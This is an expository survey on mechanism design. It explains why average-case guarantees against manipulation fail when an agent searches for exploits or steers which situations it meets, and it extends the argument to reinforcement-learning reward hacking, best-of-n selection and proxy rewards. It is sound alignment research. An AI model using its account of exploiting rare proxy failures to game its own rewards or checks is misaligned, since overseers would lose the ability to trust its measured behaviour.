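# Why average-case guarantees against manipulation fail when agents search for exploits

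## What a guarantee against manipulation promises, and how it is weakened

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who each know something the rule-maker does not. A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome, such as a winner, an allocation or a price. Voting rules, auctions and procedures for assigning pupils to schools are all mechanisms. The rule-maker sees only the reports, so participants may misreport to get a better result. A voter may submit a ranking she does not believe in, and a bidder may offer less than a painting is worth to him. Much of the theory concerns rules under which misreporting never benefits the person who does it. Many rules in use don't meet that standard, and their designers settle for showing that misreporting rarely helps, or helps little on average, when situations follow some fixed probability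 distribution. A participant who looks for the exceptions does not meet situations in those proportions, so it is unclear how much of the assurance remains.

### Misreports and what they pay

In an election with seven voters and three candidates, A, B and C, each voter submits a ranking. The candidate with the most first places wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. Three voters prefer A to B to C, three prefer B to C to A, and the seventh prefers C to B to A. These true rankings form a profile, which is the full set of participants' preferences or values. If everyone votes truthfully, A and B tie with three votes each and A wins, which is the worst result for the seventh voter. If she ranks B first instead, B wins with four votes. Her misreport is a manipulation because it gets her a better result, and the profile is manipulable because it allows one. If one of B's supporters had truly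 preferred A to B to C, the truthful count would be four for A, two for B and one for C, and no single voter could get a better result by misreporting under the same voting rule.

Suppose the seventh voter values a win for C at 1, for B at 0.6 and for A at 0. No ballot she casts can elect C, so the most she can gain at the original profile is 0.6.

A sealed-bid auction works similarly. In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays his own bid. A bidder values a painting at 10, and his only rival values it at 7 and bids 7. A truthful bid of 10 wins and leaves him no surplus at all, while a bid a shade above 7 also wins and leaves him almost 3. Write $v$ for the profile, $v_{-i}$ for everyone's values except those of participant $i$, and $u_i(r, v_{-i})$ for what participant $i$, whose true value is $v_i$, gets by reporting $r$ while the others report truthfully. The misreport gain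 is then

$$g_i(v) = \sup_{r}\,\big[\,u_i(r, v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i})\,\big],$$

the most that participant $i$ could gain at that profile by misreporting (the supremum covers cases like the auction, where the gain comes as close to 3 as one likes without reaching it). Lubin and Parkes (2012), in *Approximate Strategyproofness*, a survey of weakened guarantees, call this quantity ex post regret, and papers on auctions designed by machine learning shorten the name to regret.

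A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible, or DSIC, when telling the truth is best for every participant, whatever the others report. In symbols, $g_i(v) = 0$ for every participant $i$ and every profile $v$. The second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, has this property. Let the highest rival bid be $p$. A bidder with value $v$ either wins and gets a surplus of $v - p$, or loses and gets 0, whatever they bid. A truthful bid wins when $v$ exceeds $p$ and loses when $v$ is below $p$, so it always gives the better of the two outcomes. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a numerical example. Against a rival bid of 7, a bidder with value 10 gets a surplus of 3 from bidding either 10 or 12, but nothing from bidding 5. A bidder with value 5 who bids 8 wins, pays 7, and loses 2.

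DSIC is attractive because participants don't need to guess what the others will do, and the designer can predict their behaviour without knowing what they believe about each other. Lubin and Parkes add that an analyst can reasonably treat the reports as true preferences and use them to improve the mechanism later.

### Why designers accept less

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if at least three alternatives can win and voters may rank them in any order, a deterministic voting rule that no voter can ever manipulate must be a dictatorship, where one fixed voter's preferences decide the outcome. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for Three Alternatives* names payments and restrictions on preferences as the two best-known ways around the theorem. Restricted preferences help, for example, when a town must place a fire station along one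 street and every resident wants it as near as possible to a favourite spot. Choosing the median of the reported spots is then DSIC, because a resident who exaggerates can only push the median away from their own spot. Most elections have neither payments nor restricted preferences. Similar impossibility results hold for stable matching and for some markets with many buyers and sellers.

Practitioners often choose a manipulable rule even when a DSIC rule exists. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) observe in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* that most real-world auctions are first-price. They note that the U.S. Treasury has sold bills since 1929 in auctions where winners pay what they bid, and that several large exchanges for display advertising had just switched to first-price rules because ad buyers thought them more transparent. Manipulable rules are often easier to explain.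 The standard DSIC auction for bundles of goods also requires bidders to bid on every bundle, which may be far more work than they can do.

Whatever the theorems permit, a designer can often verify only an average. Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, treat the mechanism as a black box that a tester can query with bids of her choice. With $n$ players and two possible bids each, there are $2^n$ combinations, and a single violation could be in any of them. The number of queries a reliable test needs grows at about that rate, and for forty players it is roughly a trillion. They therefore test something weaker, namely whether the mechanism is far from every DSIC one, where distance is the share of its outputs that would have to change. Balcan and colleagues point out that samples of participants' values cannot measure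 a worst-case quantity either, so they estimate averages instead.

### Weaker promises

The most direct way to relax DSIC is to allow a small gain but to cap it at every profile:

$$g_i(v) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every participant } i \text{ and every profile } v.$$

This bound on the gain from manipulation holds in every case. In *Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation*, Schummer (1999) justifies it with one premise, that players who have little to gain by manipulating will not bother. Finding a manipulation may require hard-to-get information about the others or difficult computation, or it may trouble the conscience, and a gain too small to outweigh these burdens is not worth pursuing. The argument needs no assumption about what the players know, because the cap applies even to a player who knows everything.

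Everywhere bounds are hard to get in voting. If the seventh voter's value for B rises from 0.6 to 0.99, her gain from misreporting rises to 0.99 too. Lubin and Parkes note that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case gain over all utilities is 1 whenever a voting rule is not DSIC. Randomisation helps by making any one ballot shift the odds only slightly, and Birrell and Pass show in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* that a randomised, approximately DSIC rule can approximate any deterministic one. But for rules that merge many rankings into one collective ranking, *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) measures how many times more utility a voter can obtain by lying, and finds that this ratio is large in the worst case for every rule it considers.

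A designer can instead tolerate large gains, provided they come up at few profiles:

$$\Pr_{v \sim D}\big[\,g_i(v) > 0\,\big] \le \delta.$$

Here $D$ is the test distribution, the distribution of profiles under which the guarantee was proved or measured. Friedgut and colleagues describe the hope behind such a guarantee, that manipulation might be possible so rarely that one can neglect it in practice. Their own analysis makes every profile equally likely, an assumption they call unrealistic for most real elections. They note in a footnote that, for any voting rule, one can choose a distribution that puts all its weight on the non-manipulable profiles, which makes the rule appear immune to manipulation.

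A related guarantee bounds the average misreport gain, $\mathbb{E}_{v \sim D}[g_i(v)] \le \varepsilon$. An average-case guarantee is a bound on either the probability of a manipulable profile or the average misreport gain, under a stated distribution. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) gives a recent example of both. A consumer who under-reports her demand for electricity profits only if the lie moves the day-ahead price, which happens only if everyone else's total demand falls within a narrow interval next to a step in the supply curve. With $n$ participants, the probability of that event is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the expected gain shrinks at the same rate.

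Two mechanisms can have the same average gain from manipulation but very different maximum gains. In one, a participant might be able to gain 0.1 at every profile. In the other, he might be able to gain 100 at one profile in 1,000 and nothing at the rest. The average gain is 0.1 in both, since $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$.

| | Gain of 0.1 at every profile | Gain of 100 at one profile in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
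| Largest misreport gain | 0.1 | 100 |
| Share of manipulable profiles | 100% | 0.1% |
| Average misreport gain | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The right-hand mechanism would rank far ahead of the left-hand one by the number of manipulable profiles, but far behind it by a bound that must hold at every profile. Suppose that working out a manipulation reduces a participant's payoff by 1. Nobody then has reason to try under the left-hand mechanism. Under the right-hand one, a participant who can recognise the rare profile nets 99, and one who can make that profile occur more often raises the average gain.

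The remaining weakening leaves the gains at single profiles alone and takes the average over the others' values before the participant chooses a report. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible, or BIC, if telling the truth is best on average when the others are truthful and their values follow a known distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v_{-i} \sim D}\big[\,u_i(r, v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i})\,\big] \le 0 \quad \text{for every true value } v_i \text{ and every report } r.$$

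The average misreport gain is calculated as if the participant could choose a different report for each profile. Under Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC), the participant must choose one report before knowing the profile, so a lie is beneficial only if its gains against some rivals outweigh its losses against others.

An example shows how wide the gap can be. Garrido-Merchán considers a first-price auction between two bidders with independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids half his value. Suppose instead that the bidders report their values, the higher report wins, and the winner pays half of what he reported. Against a truthful rival, a bidder with value $v$ who reports $r$ wins with probability $r$ and has an expected payoff of $r(v - r/2)$. This is largest at $r = v$, so the rule is BIC. Yet when a bidder with value 0.8 meets a rival with value 0.2,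 he pays 0.4 if he reports truthfully and could win the same item for 0.1 by reporting just above 0.2. If he always learned the rival's value before reporting, he would earn 0.55 on average, compared with 0.32 from reporting truthfully.

The bidder also doesn't need inside knowledge if the designer has the distribution wrong. Suppose the rival's values actually fall between 0 and 0.5. Then a report of 0.5 always wins (ties aside) and earns the bidder 0.55, while truthful reporting earns 0.4. Lubin and Parkes call mechanisms that are BIC but not DSIC "necessarily fragile" for this reason. Schummer had criticized approximate Bayesian guarantees on related grounds. They may accept a small probability of a very large gain, which assumes that the players know no more than the planner.

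*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) also questions the premise that people ignore small gains. It argues that guarantees for large markets limit how much each participant could gain by misreporting alone, but assume that everyone will settle for a nearly optimal report. If even a small fraction do not, the outcome can be far from the prediction.

### A reward function as a mechanism with one participant

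In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to collect more reward. The designer writes the reward, and the agent's behaviour follows from it. Garrido-Merchán describes this as mechanism design with a single agent. In this analogy, the reward function corresponds to the payment rule, the behaviour the designer wants corresponds to the desired outcome, and incentive compatibility means that the agent does not benefit from gaming the reward.

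What the designer can write down is usually a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward that measures what she wants. Gaming means raising the proxy while lowering the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this exact. With $J$ for the expected total reward of a policy, a proxy is hackable if there are two available policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

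$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

One example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the true rewards are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, at least when the robot only chooses which rooms to clean.

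The attic proxy is reasonably good on average. The robot has eight possible cleaning plans, and of the sixteen pairs in which the proxy strictly prefers one plan to the other, it reverses the true order in only one. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, one reversed pair is enough to make a proxy hackable. Their definition is therefore a worst-case standard, like DSIC, and it is so strict that few useful proxies meet it. An average-case guarantee would correspond to a proxy that agrees with the true reward on the behaviours someone happened to test.

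The analogy is imperfect because a robot's route through the house, unlike a bidder's report, cannot be true or false. Economists study hidden actions as moral hazard, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models reward design this way, treating the agent like a worker who shifts effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) combines the problems of false reports and hidden actions. In its model, the agent reports its type, which includes its preferences and abilities, and then acts under a reward schedule that may depend on the report. The designer therefore has to deter lying, disobedience, and lying followed by disobedience.

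Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC) and the everywhere bound hold whatever the distribution of situations. The other four promises depend on that distribution: a bound on the share of manipulable profiles, a bound on the average gain, Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC), and a proxy that did well in testing. They describe a participant who meets situations in the proportions the designer assumed. An optimizer is any process that searches for higher payoff, from trial and error that keeps the best attempt to full reinforcement learning. It may meet situations in different proportions, or learn which situation it is in before it reports, so these four promises may offer less protection against it.

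## How search turns a small probability into a large one

In the earlier mechanism, a participant can gain 100 by misreporting at one profile in 1,000 and nothing at the rest, so its average gain is 0.1. An optimizer that can only search for the best report earns that 0.1 per round on average, however capable it is. If it can also influence which profiles it faces, it may raise that average to as much as 100.

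### A perfect optimizer that cannot choose its profiles

Suppose an agent takes part in this mechanism once a day. Each day's profile comes from the test distribution $D$, whatever the agent did on earlier days, and the other participants report truthfully. The agent sees the whole profile before it reports and always finds the best report. On 999 days in 1,000, no report does better than the truthful one. On the remaining day, the agent gains 100 by misreporting, so its average gain is 0.1 per day.

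This holds for any mechanism. Let $r$ be the report the agent picks, by whatever method. By the definition of the misreport gain,

$$u_i(r, v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i}) \le g_i(v) \quad \text{at every profile } v,$$

and averaging both sides over $D$ shows that the agent gains at most $\mathbb{E}_{v \sim D}[g_i(v)]$. The misreport gain is already a maximum over all reports, so a better optimizer cannot exceed it.

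An agent with less information usually gains less from manipulation. In *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2012) study a coalition of voters who have only probabilistic beliefs about everyone else's votes. Their method samples possible profiles of the other votes from those beliefs. Because the coalition must choose one set of ballots for all of these profiles, the method computes the set that makes the coalition's candidate win in as many samples as possible.

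The average-case guarantee therefore survives any amount of optimization under three conditions:

- Profiles follow $D$ and arrive independently of anything the agent does.
- The other participants behave as the designer assumed, which usually means truthfully.
- The designer measured the misreport gain correctly, so that $g_i(v)$ really is the most the agent could gain at $v$.

### Many tries, and the best of many

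Over $N$ days, the chance that the agent meets at least one exploitable profile is $1 - (1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the share of exploitable profiles. With $p = 0.001$ and $N = 5{,}000$, it is about 99.3%. This is consistent with the guarantee because the agent expects five exploitable days and a total gain of 500, which is still an average of 0.1 per day.

Designers who care only about average losses can ignore this problem, but an average is the wrong quantity to bound for a designer who must avoid even a single large loss. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses the second designer's concern by forecasting how the risk of rare behaviours grows as a language model answers more queries. It relies on the hope that, for many kinds of risk, past queries are representative of future ones, so it assumes that nobody is choosing queries to elicit those behaviours.

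Steering means changing how often exploitable situations arise, rather than just responding to them. Selection is a limited form of steering. Suppose an advertiser can enter only one auction a day but can first inspect $N$ of them and recognise an exploitable one. The chance that he enters an exploitable auction is again $1 - (1-p)^N$, but now his average gain per auction entered is 100 times that probability. This is about 1 if he inspects 10 auctions, 9.5 if he inspects 100, 63 if he inspects 1,000 and 99.3 if he inspects 5,000.

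The advertiser chooses one of the $N$ auctions he inspected, so the chance that it is exploitable is at most the sum of their chances, $Np$. Likewise, his gain in the chosen auction is at most the total gain available in all $N$, which averages $N \cdot \mathbb{E}_D[g]$. Both bounds hold for any selection rule. Ten auctions contain an expected total gain of 1, and the advertiser collects nearly all of it in the single auction he enters, but the average per auction inspected is still at most 0.1. Whether selection breaks the guarantee therefore depends on whether the designer cares about losses per auction on offer or per auction entered.

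Developers of language models use the same procedure under the name best-of-$n$: the model writes $n$ answers, a scoring program ranks them, and the user sees the top one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of the winner. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random answer scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, answer $y$ wins with probability

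$$F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n,$$

since all $n$ answers must score at most as high as $y$, and not all of them may score lower. This difference is never more than $n$ times $F(y) - F^-(y)$, the original probability of $y$, so selection makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as before.

An agent that can create profiles has no such cap. If its actions can produce the exploitable profile every time, its average gain rises from 0.1 to 100, even though the mechanism and the gain from misreporting at each profile stay the same.

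### Bounds for a changed distribution

Most steering falls between these extremes. Let $Q$ be the distribution of profiles the agent actually faces. How much the average gain can rise depends on the distance between $Q$ and $D$, which can be measured in several ways.

The simplest is the density ratio $Q(v)/D(v)$, which is how many times more common a profile has become. Misreport gains are never negative, because the agent can always tell the truth, so

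$$\mathbb{E}_Q[g] = \mathbb{E}_D\!\left[\frac{Q}{D}\, g\right] \le \left(\max_v \frac{Q(v)}{D(v)}\right) \mathbb{E}_D[g].$$

If no profile becomes more than ten times as common, the average gain grows at most tenfold. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyses a method that limits how much more common any action can become. The agent ranks the actions in a set of human demonstrations by their proxy reward and picks at random from the top share $q$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as common, so the average hidden loss grows by at most that factor. With $q = 0.01$, an average loss of 0.1 becomes 10 if the top hundredth contains all the harmful actions. Carey also shows that an agent can perform arbitrarily badly if it takes actions that never appear in the demonstrations. Similarly, if the agent can create a profile that had probability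 zero under $D$, the density ratio is infinite and the old average gives no bound.

A second measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,D) = \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\ln \frac{Q(v)}{D(v)}\right].$$

It is zero when the two distributions are equal. Its unit is the nat, or the bit if the logarithm has base 2. Suppose $Q$ puts all its weight on an event $E$ that had probability $p$ under $D$. The logarithm is concave, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and

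$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\ln \frac{D(v)}{Q(v)}\right] \ge -\ln \sum_{v \in E} D(v) = \ln \frac{1}{p}.$$

Turning the one-in-1,000 event into a certainty therefore takes a divergence of at least $\ln 1000$, about 6.9 nats or 10 bits. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper on storing and querying scanned text, proves this bound and shows that keeping the outcomes within the event in their original proportions achieves it. The minimum divergence grows slowly as events get rarer. For a one-in-a-million event, it is 13.8 nats, only twice as much.

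Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-$n$ selection produces a divergence of at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. For the advertiser who inspects 5,000 auctions, the bound is 7.5 nats, while the true divergence is about 6.8. He almost always finds an exploitable auction within 5,000, so inspecting more changes little.

Partial steering requires a much smaller shift in the distribution. The table shows the same mechanism when the agent raises the share of exploitable profiles and leaves the proportions among the others unchanged. The last column gives the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(Q\,\|\,D) = \mathbb{E}_D[(Q/D - 1)^2]$, which weights large density ratios more heavily than KL does.

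| Exploitable share | Average gain | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 999 |

A hundredfold increase in the average gain takes only 0.37 nats. Knowing that $Q$ is close to $D$ in KL divergence is therefore little comfort when the gains sit in a few profiles. The general KL bound makes the same point. For any $\lambda > 0$,

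$$\mathbb{E}_Q[g] \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,D) + \ln \mathbb{E}_D\big[e^{\lambda g}\big]}{\lambda}.$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) also derives from the concavity of the logarithm. The right-hand side can't be calculated from the average gain alone, because it contains the average of $e^{\lambda g}$, which depends heavily on the largest gains. In a mechanism with a gain of 0.1 at every profile, the bound approaches 0.1 as $\lambda$ grows, for any finite divergence. In the mechanism with rare gains of 100, the bound is at least 10 for every $\lambda$ once the divergence reaches 0.37 nats.

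The chi-squared divergence gives a bound that needs only the mean and the variance of the gain. Since $Q/D - 1$ averages zero under $D$, subtracting a constant from $g$ makes no difference, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[g] - \mathbb{E}_D[g] = \mathbb{E}_D\!\left[\Big(\tfrac{Q}{D} - 1\Big)\big(g - \mathbb{E}_D[g]\big)\right] \le \sqrt{\chi^2(Q\,\|\,D)\cdot \mathrm{Var}_D(g)}.$$

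In the example, the variance is 9.99. At an exploitable share of 10%, the bound on the increase is $\sqrt{9.81 \times 9.99} = 9.9$, and adding the original 0.1 gives the 10 in the table. If the gain is 0.1 at every profile, the variance is zero and steering cannot raise the average. A designer who publishes the variance of the misreport gain along with its average therefore gives a much better idea of how well the mechanism will resist steering.

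Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound of this kind for reward functions. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and measure the correlation $\rho$ between the proxy reward and the true reward in the situations that this policy visits. An agent then optimizes the proxy and visits other situations. With each reward measured in its standard deviations under the base policy,

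$$\text{true improvement} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy improvement} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the theorem guarantees an improvement in the true reward only if the proxy reward rises by more than 0.44 standard deviations. With a divergence of 999, the table's value for full steering, the proxy reward has to rise by more than 13.8 standard deviations.

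These are upper limits on the damage, and an actual optimizer might do far less. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that selection can come close to the limit. The setting is a scoring program whose squared error averages $\varepsilon^2$ over the answers a language model normally gives. Selecting the highest-scoring of $N$ answers makes no answer more than $N$ times as likely, so the squared error of the selected answer averages at most $N\varepsilon^2$, and its typical error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss of true quality grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors. A moderate $N$ can still help, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but past some point the errors outweigh that benefit.

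### Rare situations, rare misreports and feedback

An exploit can also be rare because few reports work, even if every profile is exploitable. Suppose that at every profile, exactly one report in 1,000 gains the agent 100 over telling the truth, and the rest gain nothing. A random misreport then gains 0.1 on average, as before. But the agent chooses its own report, so an optimizer that finds the right one gains 100 in every round without any steering.

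Lu and colleagues write that the practical importance of manipulation in voting depends on how likely manipulable profiles are, whether manipulators can detect them, and whether they can compute a suitable misreport. Only the first is a property of the distribution, while the other two depend on the agent's information and computing power. An agent that knows the rule and has a good model of the other participants can test reports in simulation, where failed attempts have no consequences.

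How long the search takes depends on what the agent learns from a failure. A wrong code on a combination lock gives no hint about the right one. If the lock has 1,000 possible codes, random guessing takes 1,000 tries on average, and trying the codes in order takes about 500. A bidder looking for the lowest winning bid against a fixed rival learns from each win or loss whether to go lower or higher. If there are 1,024 possible levels, he can bid in the middle of the remaining range each time and find the right level in ten bids.

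An exploit's low probability protects well against blind sampling but poorly against a search with informative feedback. Blind sampling needs about $1/p$ tries to find an exploit of probability $p$, while an ideal search that halves the possibilities each time needs about $\log_2(1/p)$. For a one-in-a-million exploit, blind sampling needs about a million tries and the ideal search about 20. Similarly, ten yes-or-no answers provide up to ten bits of information, which is about the KL divergence required to make a one-in-1,000 event certain.

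Most optimizers fall somewhere between the lock and the bidder. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly makes small changes that raise the payoff, can follow a slope towards an exploit but has no direction to follow where the payoff is flat. Testers also choose between sampling and searching. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* samples queries and extrapolates from them, and notes that a tester could instead optimize for the rare behaviour directly. The two approaches rely on different assumptions about how results carry over to actual use.

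### Ways out of the guarantee

Since the guarantee holds under all three conditions, an agent can earn more than the average only if one of them fails.

**The agent chooses or changes its situations.** A bidder may pick which auctions to enter, or place bids today that change the prices in tomorrow's auctions. Reinforcement learning agents do this routinely, because their actions determine what they encounter next. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives an extreme case. An agent can move to any of $n$ states and stay there, and the observed reward is wrong in at most two of them. One state shows the highest reward, 1, but its true reward is only $1/n$, while another shows the lowest reward and has a true reward of 1. With 1,000 states, an agent that moved at random would see a false reward on 0.2% of its steps. An agent that maximises observed reward tries the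 states and settles in the one that falsely shows 1. From then on, it sees a false reward on every step and gets 0.999 less true reward per step than the best policy would.

The average gain from misreporting depends on how the other agents behave, and they adapt too. Suppose an agent can gain 100 by misreporting whenever its rivals' bids fall within a narrow band, and truthful bids do so 0.1% of the time. If the rivals learn to bid below their values, and their new bids fall in the band 5% of the time, the agent's average gain rises from 0.1 to 5, even though the agent did nothing to cause the change. Adaptation could also move the bids out of the band and remove the opportunity. The designer can't tell which will happen from a guarantee that covers only truthful rivals.

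**The designer measured the gain with too weak a search.** Computing $g_i(v)$ requires finding the best misreport at $v$. In the mechanism where one report in 1,000 gains 100 at every profile, a tester who tries one random misreport per profile measures an average gain of 0.1. If she tries 100 per profile, she finds the exploit at about 9.5% of profiles and measures an average of 9.5, but the true average is 100. This problem comes up with learned auctions, where the published figures usually come from a numerical search. The guarantee can fail even if the distribution of profiles stays the same, because the reported average was never an upper bound on the gain.

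When several of these failures occur together, their effects can multiply. If the tester's search found only a tenth of the true gain and the agent then makes exploitable profiles ten times as common, the actual average gain is 100 times the published figure.

### What a learner needs

An agent that doesn't know where the exploits are can learn from experience only if it gets repeated attempts. A bidder in thousands of auctions a day can experiment in the auctions themselves. A voter in a one-off election cannot try different ballots and compare the results, although she may be able to simulate the election.

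The agent also needs feedback that it can distinguish from noise. As a rule of thumb, detecting a difference of $\Delta$ between two average payoffs takes about $(\sigma/\Delta)^2$ observations, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. If unrelated factors give payoffs a standard deviation of 10, an average advantage of 0.1 takes around 10,000 rounds to detect, while an advantage of 100 is obvious after one round.

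Researchers who study learning algorithms measure their performance by learning regret, which is how much less an algorithm earned than the best fixed action in hindsight. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, write it as

$$\text{learning regret} = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{a,t} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{a_t,t},$$

where $x_{a,t}$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the algorithm took. An algorithm is no-regret if its expected learning regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so that the average per round goes to zero.

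Learning regret differs from misreport gain because its benchmark is a single action held fixed throughout rather than the best report at each profile. In the earlier auction where the winner pays half his report, a learner that looks only for the best fixed report finds no improvement, even though the average misreport gain is well above zero.

Standard bounds on learning regret give a rough idea of how many rounds a learner needs. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and $K$ possible reports, well-known algorithms keep their expected learning regret below $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$ if they see what every report would have earned, and below $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$ if they see only the payoff of the report they made. Suppose one particular misreport beats the truth by $\Delta$ per round on average. The learner is sure to do better than the truth, in expectation, once $T\Delta$ exceeds its learning regret, which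 happens after about

$$\frac{\ln K}{2\Delta^2} \ \text{rounds with full feedback, or} \ \ \frac{2K\ln K}{\Delta^2} \ \text{rounds with its own payoff only.}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 possible reports, and we rescale payoffs so that a gain of 100 becomes 1. One misreport works at the exploitable profiles and does no harm elsewhere. $\Delta$ is 0.001 if the learner cannot tell profiles apart or influence them, but it rises to 1 if the learner can bring about the exploitable profile every time.

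| | Sees what every report would have earned | Sees only its own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes profiles as they come | 3.5 million rounds | 14 billion rounds |
| Always faces the exploitable profile | 4 rounds | 14,000 rounds |

Steering makes the advantage 1,000 times larger, which reduces the number of rounds needed by the square of that, a factor of a million. An agent that can recognise exploitable profiles but not produce them needs a number of rounds between these two cases. It can treat those profiles as a separate learning problem, but only one round in 1,000 provides data for it, so the agent needs about 4,000 rounds with full feedback or 14 million if it sees only its own payoff.

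These numbers of rounds suffice even for the worst possible sequence of payoffs, and many learners will need far fewer. If payoffs carry no noise, an agent that always faces the exploitable profile can try each of the 1,000 reports once. The counts also exclude the time needed to discover how to steer, which may be the harder task. Learning regret is calculated with the sequence of situations held fixed, so an algorithm can have low learning regret and still miss every opportunity to change that sequence.

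Another participant may take such an opportunity instead. Braverman and colleagues study a seller who knows that a buyer uses one of several common no-regret algorithms. In the early rounds, the seller gives the item away whenever the buyer bids high. Once the algorithm has learned to bid high, the seller charges high prices. Over many rounds, the seller can collect almost everything the goods are worth to the buyer. The buyer's algorithm still has low learning regret, because no single bid, held fixed throughout, would have earned much more.

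## Voting and matching: how rare manipulable profiles are, and who finds them

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that a manipulable profile exists. With 100 voters and four alternatives there are $24^{100}$ profiles, or about $10^{138}$, and the theorem doesn't rule out a reasonable rule that is manipulable at just one of them, which an election would almost certainly never produce by chance. Between 2008 and 2012, several groups of mathematicians proved that the number of manipulable profiles is always much larger, at least when the electorate is big enough.

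### How small the share can be

Their theorems all use the uniform distribution, under which every profile of $n$ voters is equally likely, so the chance of drawing a manipulable profile is the share of profiles that are manipulable.

The theorems must also exclude rules that are almost immune to manipulation. A dictatorship with the winner changed at a handful of profiles has very few manipulable profiles, but nobody would want to use it. The distance between two rules is the share of profiles at which they pick different winners, and a rule is $\varepsilon$-far from the non-manipulable rules if its distance from each of them is at least $\varepsilon$. The non-manipulable rules are those in which one fixed voter chooses from a fixed list, and those with only two possible winners in which extra support never hurts a candidate.

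Friedgut and colleagues settled the case of three alternatives. They pick a profile at random and replace one voter's ranking with a random one. Let $M_i$ be the probability that this change benefits voter $i$. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i \ge C\varepsilon^6,$$

for some constant $C$ that doesn't depend on the rule or the number of voters. The bound improves to $C'\varepsilon^2$ if the rule is neutral, which means that it treats all alternatives alike. A random change by a random voter therefore succeeds with probability at least $C'\varepsilon^2/n$ under a neutral rule. Friedgut and colleagues describe $C'$ as reasonable but $C$ as extremely low.

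For four or more alternatives, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved that a neutral rule that is $\varepsilon$-far from every dictatorship satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{the profile is manipulable}] \ge \frac{\varepsilon^2}{10^4\, n^3\, q^{30}},$$

where $q$ is the number of alternatives.

Neutrality is a stronger requirement than it looks. Suppose two voters choose between $a$ and $b$ and disagree. The rule has to pick one of them, say $a$. If the voters now swap ballots, a rule that treats voters alike must still pick $a$, while a rule that treats alternatives alike must pick $b$. Most common voting rules break ties without regard to who cast which ballot, so in general they can't be neutral. Some elections also have candidates on the ballot who are not eligible to win. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*,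 removed the condition, at the price of a much smaller bound:

$$\Pr[\text{the profile is manipulable}] \ge \frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\, n^{67}\, q^{166}}.$$

### Why there must be many

Isaksson and colleagues give a geometric proof. They treat every profile as a point, join two points with a line if they differ in only one voter's ranking, and colour each point according to the winner. Wherever a line joins two colours, one voter can change the winner by changing her ballot.

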